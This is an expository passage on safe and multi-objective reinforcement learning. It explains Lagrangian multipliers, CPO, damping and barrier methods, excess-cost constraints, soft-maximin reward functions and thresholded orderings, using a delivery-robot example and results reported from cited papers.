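$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where *J*(π) is the expected return of policy π, *J*<sub>C</sub>(π) is its expected total cost and *d* is the limit. For the delivery robot, *d* might be two breakages per shift, which an office manager can judge more easily than a penalty weight.

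The standard way to solve this problem is to combine the return and the limit in one formula, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

While the *multiplier* λ is fixed, λ*d* is a constant, so the agent simply learns from the task reward minus λ times the cost. The algorithm then measures the policy's cost and updates the multiplier:

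$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d),\; 0\big)$$

The learning rate η sets how much the multiplier changes at each update. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it, but never drops below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, uses the same idea.

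SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page of documentation for a software library, gives an example with a limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and an episode cost of 50. By the rule above, the multiplier rises to 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876. Suppose that the policy's cost then falls to 40, 28 and 15:

| Update | Cost | Cost minus limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
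| 1 | 50 | 25 | 0.876 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 1.401 |
| 3 | 28 | 3 | 1.506 |
| 4 | 15 | −10 | 1.156 |

### Why multipliers overshoot

In this example, the multiplier keeps rising until the third update, although the cost has been falling all along. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it peaks just as the violation ends, when the policy needs no further correction. The policy then becomes overcautious, the multiplier slowly falls, and the cost climbs past the limit again.

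The multiplier's starting value and learning rate are both hard to set. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the OmniSafe library, warns that large values can leave the agent with a low reward and small ones can let it violate the limit. Achiam and colleagues found that a starting multiplier of 1,000 kept costs within the limit on simpler robots but could substantially reduce the return.

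A high starting value also does not protect against skills the agent learns later. On Ant-Circle, a policy trained with a multiplier stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. Leaving the safe region then brought more reward than before, and the multiplier could not rise fast enough to compensate.

If the limit is zero and costs are never negative, the policy can never be below the limit, so the update can raise the multiplier but never lower it. This may help explain a result in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), where methods based on multipliers could no longer earn a reasonable reward after the limit was tightened from the customary 25 to 0. The paper attributes this to unstable training.

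Sometimes the multiplier cannot settle at any value. Suppose the delivery robot can again drive carefully, briskly or recklessly, and the limit is two breakages per shift. The brisk policy meets the limit exactly but never scores highest under a linear penalty. The reckless policy scores highest when the multiplier is below 2, and the careful policy does when it is above 2. The multiplier therefore hovers around 2 while the robot alternates between careful and reckless shifts, meeting the limit only on average.

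### Guarantees that hold on average

The update rule itself shows why a multiplier controls the average over training. Each update changes the multiplier by at least η times the excess cost (by more only when the floor of zero applies). Adding up *K* updates and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{K+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta K}$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess over the limit shrinks towards zero or below as training continues. For example, if the multiplier never exceeds 2 and the learning rate is 0.035, the average excess across 1,000 updates is at most about 0.06. With a limit of 25, half of the policies could still reach 50 while the other half stay at 0.

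Achiam and colleagues point out that only the policy at convergence is sure to satisfy the limit, and an oscillating run may not converge. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary point should therefore check that particular policy against the limit. If the robot learns in a real building, any violations during training happen there too. For this reason, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) warns that the method may be unsuitable when safety matters during training.

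### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to the limit. At each update, the algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy would affect its return and its cost. It then chooses the change that most improves the return while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. It calculates a new multiplier each time, so past violations do not accumulate in it. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the algorithm takes a step chosen only to reduce the cost.

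The theoretical version of this update comes with a bound on the cost of the next policy:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here δ limits how far the policy can move, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost that choosing the next action by the new policy makes in any one state. The bound is very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε.

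CPO did better in experiments than the bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues tested a moving point, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid on running in circles. They also tested the point and the four-legged robot on collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every case, while the ordinary multiplier often corrected too much or too little.

Later tests were less favourable. Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. Five tasks reward running forward and penalise excessive speed, and four reward reaching goals and penalise entering unsafe areas. The cost limit was 25 in every task, and CPO ended above it on several, with an average cost of 28.1 on Hopper and 33.3 on CarButton.

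### Damping, barriers and fixed exact penalties

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) applies control theory to the problem of late corrections. It treats the ordinary multiplier as integral control, which responds to accumulated error, and adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to the violation's rate of change. In the numerical example, adding 0.02 times the current excess to each multiplier gives weights of 1.376, 1.701, 1.566 and 0.956. The weight now peaks at the second update and starts to fall before the cost reaches the limit.

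The same paper introduces a way to make the method insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost. The ordinary update is very sensitive to them. If an engineer records costs in units 100 times smaller, each violation becomes 100 times larger, and so does each update to the multiplier, while the correct multiplier becomes 100 times smaller. Each update is therefore 10,000 times larger relative to the correct multiplier.

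Evidence on damping is mixed. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) found that damping reduced oscillation. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference from the ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, the damped method recovered from violations faster than the ordinary one on seven of nine tasks, but it scored only 6.4 on PointGoal, compared with 21.8 for the ordinary method. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends damping with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The ordinary and damped updates are special cases of this extended method, and the paper reports less oscillation in simulation.

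A *barrier function* penalises the policy before it reaches the limit. A common choice adds (1/*t*) ln(*d* − *J*<sub>C</sub>) to the objective, which falls without bound as the cost *J*<sub>C</sub> approaches the limit *d*. Suppose each unit of cost adds 2 units of return and the limit is 10. The objective is then highest at a cost of 10 − 1/(2*t*), which is 9.5 for *t* = 1 and 9.95 for *t* = 10. The policy stays slightly inside the limit, whereas a squared penalty would let it go slightly over.

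The logarithm is undefined beyond the limit, so training has to start from a policy whose cost is already within it. Training also relies on noisy estimates of the cost, so an update can push the true cost over the limit before any estimate shows it. This may be why IPO, a barrier method, ended above the limit on eight of the nine tasks in the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues.

A linear penalty is exact above a finite weight, so the designer could also fix a large weight and never update it. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies this approach for policies that must stay in states from which they can still avoid failure. If training also rewards the policy for varying its actions, a large penalty still brings it close to the constrained solution. However, Belouadah and colleagues note that a large weight also amplifies noise in the estimates that guide learning. A weight that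 is safe in theory may therefore prevent the agent from learning the task, as it did on Ant-Circle.

### CSPO

Belouadah and colleagues ran this comparison to test CSPO, their method, which combines a multiplier with a squared term. They trained each method for ten million steps, with five runs per task. CSPO had the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limit on all four navigation tasks. On PointGoal, it had a return of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, compared with 21.8 at a cost of 22.0 for an ordinary multiplier. But on HalfCheetah, a method called FOCOPS had a return of 2,871, compared with 2,008 for CSPO, and both stayed within the limit.

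CSPO mainly shortens violations. The table gives the average number of training epochs that each method took to return to the limit. APPO also adds a squared term to a multiplier, but doesn't scale it by the steepness of the constraint.

| Task | CSPO | Ordinary multiplier | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| CarGoal | 4.2 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 14.0 | 4.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 26.3 | 3.2 |

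APPO recovers about as fast or faster on three of these tasks, so the squared term probably accounts for much of the improvement. Faster recovery doesn't mean fewer violations, since CSPO and the ordinary multiplier each had about 122 on Ant. CSPO also requires setting a strength parameter. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.85 on the running tasks and 0.3 on the navigation tasks. They also tested setting it automatically from the size of the violation, which controlled costs comparably but did not consistently improve the reward.

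### Limiting bad outcomes instead of the average

A policy that meets its limit may still have high costs in many episodes, because the limit applies to the expected cost. In *Saute RL*'s tests on a navigation task called Car Goal, an ordinary multiplier gave a mean cost of about 17, but 10% of episodes had a cost of 51 or more and 1% had a cost of 64 or more. The paper's method includes the remaining safety budget in the state, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. Its mean cost was 0.2, and at least 99% of episodes had zero cost. The average task score fell only from 2.91 to 2.81.

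Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, change the constraint itself. If *C* is the total cost of an episode and *b* is the budget, they require

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - b,\, 0)\big] \le 0$$

Suppose the budget is 25, and half of the episodes have a cost of 50 while the other half have a cost of 0. The average cost is 25, which satisfies an ordinary constraint. Under the new constraint, the episodes above the budget have an excess of 25 and the others have an excess of 0. The average excess is therefore 12.5, and the policy fails because episodes below the budget can't compensate for those above it.

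Moghimi and Ávila Pires still use a multiplier, but they update it based on the excess. The excess is never negative, so the multiplier could never fall if they required the excess to be exactly zero. They therefore allow a small tolerance. Their agent also observes its remaining budget. During training, they draw the starting budget at random between 0 and 30, so the designer can change it later without retraining.

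They tested the method on 22 Safety Gymnasium tasks. It matched or outperformed the other methods on the six speed-limited tasks and outperformed all of them on the sixteen navigation tasks. Part of this advantage may come from other features of the agent, such as its estimates of the whole distribution of outcomes. A comparison of variants on CarGoal1, all with a budget of 25 at test time, gives a clearer view of the constraint:

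| Constraint | Budget in training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess cost | Fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average cost | Random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost | Random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

All four variants keep the average cost below 25. With a fixed budget, constraining the excess nearly eliminates overruns but reduces the return by 18%. With random budgets, it cuts overruns by about three quarters and reduces the return by only 2%. The trained policy approaches the requirement of no excess but does not fully meet it.

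### What the designer still has to choose

The limit of 25 is a benchmark convention, and outside a benchmark someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. The multiplier can help with that decision. If it settles at 2, allowing one more unit of cost would raise the return by about 2. The method of Moghimi and Ávila Pires lets a designer test one policy at several cost limits and see how much return each increase adds.

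Conditions may also change after training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained network fixed during use but updates a multiplier after each episode. A higher multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. Updating the multiplier reduced average costs in all five test environments but also reduced the final return in four. The network predicts only an action's immediate cost, so it can miss harm that arrives several steps later.

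The choice of cost measure matters as much as the limit. Achiam and colleagues added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, which compensated for most of the violations caused by CPO's approximations. Designers also have to decide which harms to add together. In one navigation task, the standard cost combines entering hazards, touching vases and moving them. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave each of these its own budget and multiplier, the agent's reward rose from 12.5 to 14.2 and its total cost fell from 17.2 to 12.5.

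The designer must also choose whether to constrain the average or the excess. An average suits costs that add up, but a harmless shift doesn't make up for a collision with a person in another. Rare outcomes are also harder to measure. The 0.7% in the table is about 35 of 5,000 test episodes, but checking a limit on one-in-a-million accidents the same way would take many millions.

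## Combining several objectives with curved functions and thresholds

The agent maximises a weighted sum at each point in training, whether the designer fixes the penalty weight or lets a multiplier adjust it, so a compromise such as the brisk delivery policy never scores highest. The designer can still select it by applying a curved function to each objective before adding, or by ranking the objectives and setting thresholds. Some curved functions also protect whichever objective is doing worst, but those built on exponentials work only if the designer scales each objective carefully.

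### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Suppose three policies have the scores below. The middle columns subtract a linear penalty from performance, and the last column subtracts 0.1 times the square of the violation.

| Policy | Performance | Alignment | Linear, weight 0.5 | Linear, weight 1 | Linear, weight 1.5 | Squared, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
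| B | 4 | −5 | 1.5 | −1 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No linear weight selects B, because B beats C only if the weight is below 0.8 and beats A only if it is above 1.2. The squared penalty selects B at any weight between 0.08 and 0.16.

A graph with performance on one axis and alignment on the other shows why. The outcomes of all Pareto optimal policies, here A, B and C, form the *Pareto front*. Outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the best policy is the last one the line touches as it moves outward. The line from A to C passes through (5, −5), just outside B, so B lies in a dent in the front and the last point touched is always A or C. With a squared penalty, outcomes with the same reward lie on a curve instead, which can reach into the dent and touch B last.

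Tossing a coin between A and C also gives (5, −5) on average. As with alternating careful and reckless shifts, the average is better than B, with the same alignment and one more unit of performance, but half of the tosses end with an alignment score of −10. If the designer squares the violation in each outcome, the coin toss has an expected score of 0, compared with 1.5 for B.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a general version of this result. In a discounted problem, the average returns of policies that follow the same rule at every step, including random rules like the coin toss, form a convex set. A convex set has no dents, so weighted sums are enough to recover the front. Dents matter when the policy must be deterministic or the designer judges each episode separately.

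The same paper argues that weighted sums often fail for a different reason. In its tests, the objectives pushed the policy in conflicting directions in up to 53% of training steps, and adding them together early cancelled up to about 65% of the learning signal. Its method, which still uses a weighted sum, processes each objective separately, applies the weights last, and rewards the policy for behaving differently under different weights. On a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, it covered about two and a half times as much of the trade-off space as the best competing method. Weighted sums remain by far the most popular way to combine objectives, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

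### Minimising the largest shortfall

A common alternative is the *Tchebycheff* rule (also spelled Chebyshev). The designer picks an ideal value *z* for each objective, and the agent minimises its largest weighted shortfall from these ideals:

$$\min_\pi \max_i \; w_i\,(z_i - V_i(\pi))$$

Here *V<sub>i</sub>*(π) is the value of policy π on objective *i*. With equal weights and ideals of 10 for performance and 0 for alignment, the largest shortfall is 10 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C, so the rule selects B. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three Pareto optimal decision rules. A weighted sum can find only two of them, while a Tchebycheff rule with a tie-break finds all three.

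An agent may still fail to learn a policy that the rule would select. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested this on Deep-Sea Treasure, a gridworld in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. On a version with a concave front, the Chebyshev rule did substantially better than a weighted sum but still missed some solutions. Both methods also lost some solutions they had found earlier in training. A third method, which keeps a set of undominated values instead of combining them, settled after 60,000 steps, while the other two kept learning until about 150,000.

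*GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed Tchebycheff rule handles dents in the front better than a weighted sum but performs poorly if the front also has gaps. In other problems, the choice of method hardly matters. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a method that can find any point on the front, using both to reduce bias in models trained on census data. The two methods produced similar-looking fronts, although the weighted sum needed a more extensive search over weights.

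### MORE, ELA, LELA and SFELLA

A designer can also keep the addition and bend each objective first. Matthias Rolf proposed a function of this kind in 2020, called multi-objective reward exponentials, or MORE. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, proposed three variants alongside SEBA: exponential loss aversion (ELA), linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA) and split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA). Each function takes the value *x* of one objective, and the agent maximises the sum of the results:

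$$
\begin{aligned}
f_{\text{MORE}}(x) &= -e^{-x} \\
f_{\text{ELA}}(x) &= 1 - e^{-x} \\
f_{\text{LELA}}(x) &= 1 + x - e^{-x} \\
f_{\text{SFELLA}}(x) &= \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}
\end{aligned}
$$

| *x* | MORE | ELA | LELA | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −20.09 | −19.09 | −22.09 | −19.09 |
| −1 | −2.72 | −1.72 | −2.72 | −1.72 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
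| 1 | −0.37 | 0.63 | 1.63 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 3.95 | 1.39 |

ELA adds 1 to MORE's value for each objective. With a fixed number of objectives, this adds the same constant to every policy's total, so the two functions rank policies identically. Smith and colleagues added the 1 so that an objective at zero contributes nothing, which makes it easy to compare an action with doing nothing.

Despite its name, SFELLA is barely loss-averse near zero. Its slope is 1 on both sides of zero, so the two pieces join without a kink. A gain of 0.1 adds 0.095 and a loss of 0.1 subtracts 0.105. The asymmetry comes entirely from the function's curvature and grows with distance from zero. A loss of 1 counts about 2.5 times as much as a gain of 1, and a loss of 3 about 14 times as much as a gain of 3. In prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses, the slope changes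 abruptly at zero, so even a small loss weighs about twice as much as an equal gain. Its curve also flattens as losses grow, whereas SFELLA gets steeper.

### Bounded and unbounded gains

Gains are bounded under MORE and ELA, and ELA never gives an objective a value above 1. LELA and SFELLA have no upper limit on gains, but SFELLA's grow only logarithmically. The next table shows how much performance an agent needs to make up for a violation if both objectives start at zero.

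| Violation | Plain sum | SEBA | ELA | LELA | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | impossible | 1.87 | 4.57 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | impossible | 7.39 | 594 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | impossible | 21.1 | 194 million |

With two objectives, ELA rejects any violation above ln 2, or about 0.69, however large the performance gain. This gives the designer a firm limit without a separate constraint. But the agent has almost no reason to improve an objective that is already well above zero, since raising it from 3 to 10 adds only 0.05. SFELLA adds about 1.01 for the same improvement, so the agent still has a reason to pursue large gains. In principle, a large enough gain can offset any violation under SFELLA, but the last column shows that this soon stops mattering in practice.

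LELA is the most permissive of the three for violations of 1 or more. Its slope never falls below 1, so each unit of performance adds at least one unit to the total. It is therefore a poor choice for a designer who expects unlimited performance gains and wants a reliable limit on harm.

### Why the sum acts as a soft maximin

A *maximin* rule selects the policy whose lowest objective score is highest. In the first example it selects C, because the policies' lowest scores are −10, −5 and 0. A *soft maximin* gives most weight to the lowest-scoring objective but still counts the others.

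A sum of exponentials favors the objective with the lowest value because each term is steeper at lower values. Under ELA, the slope at *x* is e<sup>−*x*</sup>. If one objective is at −3 and another is at 1, a small improvement in the first raises the total about 55 times as much as the same improvement in the second. This ratio shrinks as the first objective improves. *Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) similarly describes MORE as a dynamic weighting that gives priority to the least satisfied objective at any moment.

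It's also possible to say how close the sum comes to a true maximin. With *n* objectives, the sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most *n* times that term. The largest term belongs to the worst objective, so taking logarithms gives

$$\min_i x_i - \ln n \;\le\; -\ln \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-x_i} \;\le\; \min_i x_i$$

The middle expression ranks policies exactly as MORE and ELA do. If one policy's worst objective is more than ln *n* above another's, both functions rank the first policy higher, as maximin would. This margin grows from 0.69 for two objectives to 3.4 for thirty, so the approximation to maximin gets looser as objectives are added. With thirty objectives, ELA can rank a policy higher despite a loss of up to 3.4 in one objective if the other twenty-nine do well.

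SFELLA is less strict about low scores when every objective is positive. It adds the logarithms of (*x* + 1) across objectives, which is equivalent to maximising the product of the (*x* + 1) values, a rule close to what economists call Nash welfare. SFELLA ranks an outcome of (10, 1) above (3, 3) because 11 × 2 is greater than 4 × 4, while maximin and ELA rank (3, 3) higher.

All of these functions except SEBA treat performance and alignment the same way. This is useful if the designer can't say in advance which objective will need priority, but it can also work against alignment. Suppose a delivery robot has fallen behind schedule, so that its performance is −5 while its alignment is still 0. SFELLA gives this a total of about −147. If the robot could improve its performance to −4 by causing a violation of 3, the total would rise to about −73, so it would cause the violation. Under SEBA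 it would not, because the performance term would rise by 1 while the alignment term fell by 9. A designer who uses SFELLA should therefore set the zero of the performance score at a level that the agent can easily reach.

Al-Husaini and Rolf's C-MORE gives one objective priority by subtracting a constant *c* from its value inside the exponential. If *c* is 5, an objective at 5 has the same influence as an unshifted objective at 0. Since e<sup>−(*x*−5)</sup> equals e<sup>5</sup> × e<sup>−*x*</sup>, this shift is equivalent to a penalty weight of about 148. They used C-MORE to put a robot's energy and health ahead of its curiosity, and found that agents with a weighted sum explored too much and took unnecessary risks. *Priority-objective reinforcement learning* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2021) reported an earlier experiment in which rival methods depended strongly on the exact reward values, while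 the shifted version performed adequately in every case tested. But the shift is in reward units, so the designer would have to change it if the rewards were rescaled.

### Strict maximin and worst-case weights

A strict maximin rule rejects any loss in the worst objective, however large the gain elsewhere. It ranks (0, 0) above (100, −0.1), while ELA and SFELLA both rank the second higher. The rule can also fail to select a Pareto optimal policy, because it ranks (0, 3) and (0, 5) equally. A sum of strictly increasing functions avoids this, since any improvement raises the total.

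Refusing to accept small losses becomes a bigger problem as the number of objectives grows. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) argues that an agent with dozens of objectives would usually prefer to do nothing, because almost every action is slightly bad for one of them. For example, if each action had an independent one-in-ten chance of harming each of thirty objectives, only about 4% of actions would harm none of them, and a strict maximin agent would reject the rest.

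Maximin can still work well when doing nothing isn't an option. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, applied it to language models that have to answer a prompt, with objectives such as helpfulness and safety. Their algorithm, RMOD, treats the choice as a game between the policy and an adversary that sets the weights:

$$\max_\pi \min_w \;\; \lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(\pi) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

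The weights *w<sub>g</sub>* are non-negative and add up to 1, *V<sub>g</sub>* is the expected final score on objective *g*, and the last term penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. A low λ spreads the weight over the objectives, and a high λ puts most of it on one. λ therefore acts much like the scale of the inputs in MORE.

While the model is writing, RMOD draws several candidates for the next block of text, predicts how each would affect every objective, finds the worst-case weights, and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted sum. On datasets with up to ten objectives, it achieved higher worst-case rewards than the baselines. This supports worst-case weighting as a way to avoid neglecting an objective, but RMOD doesn't solve the problem with B. Suppose the candidates score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). The third has the highest minimum score, but RMOD's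 final step can't select it, because every set of weights gives the first or second a weighted sum of at least 0.5, compared with 0.45 for the third.

### Thresholded ordering and TLO-A

The designer can rank the objectives instead of adding them. In a *lexicographic ordering*, the agent maximises the most important objective and uses the next one only to choose among policies that do equally well on the first. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed learning algorithms for this rule, proved that they converge to the right policies, and used them to impose safety constraints. However, a strict ordering leaves little room for the lower objectives. If alignment comes first, the agent prefers (0, 0) to (1000, −0.001).

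A *thresholded ordering* relaxes this by ignoring any improvement beyond a set level. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that clips the value of every objective except the last at a threshold, then compares the clipped values in order. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021) introduced *TLO-A*, the version that Smith and colleagues use as their benchmark. TLO-A puts a threshold on alignment and pursues performance once the policy has met it.

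In the first example, a threshold of −5 clips C's alignment from 0 to −5, so C ties with B, while A is lower at −10. TLO-A then selects B because it has better performance than C. With a threshold of −10 it selects A, and with a threshold of 0 it selects C. Thresholds can therefore be used to select policies in the non-convex parts of the Pareto front, which *gTLO* (2022) gives as the purpose of the method.

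A threshold also makes changes of scale easier to handle than the exponential functions do. The designer can multiply all performance scores by 100 without changing the agent's choices, because the agent only compares these scores with each other. If the units of alignment change, the designer only has to convert the threshold to the new units.

The drawback is the abrupt change at the threshold. With a threshold of −5, TLO-A ranks (4, −5) above (1000, −5.01), although the second outcome is barely more harmful. It also ranks (4, −5) above (3.9, 0), although giving up only 0.1 of performance would remove the harm. If every useful action is likely to cause more harm than the threshold allows, standing still can rank first.

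Learning such an ordering is also harder than learning a sum. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* notes that thresholded Q-learning lacks the convergence guarantee of ordinary Q-learning and finds that its practical use is more limited than earlier work suggested.

The designer can also set a threshold on every objective and let the agent maximise the unclipped values only after it has met them all. Smith and colleagues call this a stepped approximation of maximin. A mistake in one threshold affects the other objectives. With a dozen ranked objectives, an unreachable threshold on the first reduces the remaining eleven to tie-breakers, while a threshold that is too easy to meet leaves the first unprotected. Smith and colleagues prefer continuous functions partly because the designer may not know suitable thresholds in advance, and partly because a gradual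 decline in priority may fit people's values better than a sudden one.

### Scaling the inputs

Continuous functions avoid thresholds, but the designer must instead set a scale for each objective. SFELLA is meant for inputs that mostly lie between −3 and 3. At −10 its exponential is about 22,000, and at −40 it is about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup>. A standard floating-point number holds about sixteen digits, so adding a performance gain of 1 to a number as large as the second has no effect. The exponential also magnifies estimation errors, since an error of 1 in the input changes it by a factor of about 2.7. ELA is almost flat above 3, so differences between good outcomes nearly disappear.

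Smith and colleagues therefore include a scaling factor for each objective, which multiplies the value before the function is applied. They left every factor at 1 in their experiments, but suggested that a person could set them or an algorithm could calculate them. The choice can decide the outcome. In the next table, SFELLA scores the three original policies with a performance factor of 1 and four different alignment factors:

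| Alignment factor | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −22,023 | −145.8 | 0 | C |
| 0.2 | −3.99 | −0.11 | 0 | C |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0 | B |
| 0.01 | 2.29 | 1.56 | 0 | A |

The alignment factor works like a penalty weight, and the designer needs roughly the same knowledge to set it. However, the penalty is more sensitive to this factor than to a weight outside the function. Doubling an outside weight doubles the penalty, while doubling the factor from 0.5 to 1 raises SFELLA's penalty for a violation of 10 from about 147 to about 22,000.

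One proposed way to scale the objectives is to divide each one by its average absolute distance from zero. Alignment scores of −2, −4 and −6 have an average distance of 4, so they become −0.5, −1 and −1.5. The more familiar method of subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would turn them into about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, so the agent would treat the violation scored −2 as a gain.

Dividing by the average distance keeps zero in place but is risky for rare harms. If a violation of 1 occurs in one episode out of a thousand, the average distance is 0.001 and the factor is 1,000. The scaled violation is then −1,000, and the exponential penalty is too large for a standard floating-point number to represent. For such a harm, the designer would do better to decide how bad one violation is and set the factor by hand.

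## Where in the calculation a penalty is applied

After choosing a penalty's curve and scale, the designer must choose which number to apply it to: the violation at each step, the total for the episode, the average total over many episodes, or the agent's own estimate of future violations. A linear penalty comes to the same amount in every case, because weighting each violation and then adding gives the same result as adding first and then weighting. The amount of a squared penalty depends on the choice, and some of these choices rule out the ordinary learning algorithms.

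### Steps, totals and averages

Suppose the delivery robot exceeds its speed limit by 1 on ten steps of a shift. If the designer squares each step's violation, the penalty is 10. If the designer adds the violations first and squares the total, it is 100. Now suppose a shift's total is either 0 or 10, with even chances. Squaring each outcome and then averaging gives (0 + 100)/2 = 50, while squaring the average gives 5² = 25. If *v<sub>t</sub>* is the violation at step *t*, the three possible penalties are

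$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t v_t^2\Big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t v_t\Big)^2\Big], \qquad \Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t v_t\Big]\Big)^2$$

Suppose a robot commits ten violations of size 1 on half of its shifts and none on the others. A squared penalty comes to an average of 5 per shift if it is applied to each violation, 50 if it is applied to each shift's total, and 25 if it is applied to the average total across shifts.

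Squaring the violation at each step suits speeding, where the danger at any moment depends on the speed at that moment. For harm that builds up, such as a dose of radiation, it is better to square the total. The per-step penalty also depends on how often the sensors report, because splitting a violation into smaller readings shrinks the sum of their squares.

The *expected scalarised return* (ESR) is the expected utility of returns, and the *scalarised expected return* (SER) is the utility of expected returns. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) illustrate ESR with a patient, who cares about the outcome of their own treatment and not the mean over all patients. They illustrate SER with a logistics company that makes so many deliveries that only average time and fuel matter. In language model training, the corresponding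 choice is whether to apply a safety limit to each prompt or to the average over prompts.

Squaring the average number of violations can permit the behaviour that a squared penalty is normally meant to prevent. Suppose the robot commits 10 violations on a shift when it drives recklessly and none otherwise, and each violation earns 2 points. Driving recklessly on every shift scores 20 − 10² = −80, and never doing so scores 0. Driving recklessly on one shift in ten averages one violation per shift and scores 2 − 1² = 1, the highest possible score. If the designer instead squares the number of violations on each shift before averaging, the same policy scores 2 − 0.1 × 10² = −8, so the robot does best by never driving recklessly.

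### Why a curved total needs a memory

Q-learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, which breaks the value of a decision into the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. This works because past rewards are a fixed amount that the agent can ignore when comparing options. Returns no longer add up in this way under a non-linear utility function (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025, *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*).

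The square of a total shows why. If the robot has already committed *p* violations and commits *x* more, its penalty is

$$(p+x)^2 = p^2 + 2px + x^2$$

The middle term makes the penalty for each new violation increase with the number of earlier ones. Suppose that on the last step of a shift the robot can earn 4 points by committing one more violation. The extra penalty is 2*p* + 1, which is 1 after no violations, 3 after one and 5 after two. The robot should therefore take the points only if it has committed at most one violation so far. A policy whose only inputs are the robot's location and what it carries can't make this distinction.

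The usual remedy is to add a memory of past rewards to the state. The robot then learns separate values for "in this corridor with no violations so far" and "in this corridor with two". This slows learning because there are more states to visit. If the robot has 200 combinations of position and load and can commit up to 20 violations, the number of states rises from 200 to 4,200. Each further objective that needs a memory multiplies the number again.

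With the memory in place, the designer can return to a single reward per step by making each step's penalty equal to the increase in the squared total. Three violations of 1 then receive penalties of 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 3² = 9. Vamplew and colleagues suggest a method of this kind, developed by Cai and colleagues in 2023, in which an ordinary algorithm learns the expected utility directly. The drawback is that the agent no longer has a separate estimate for each objective.

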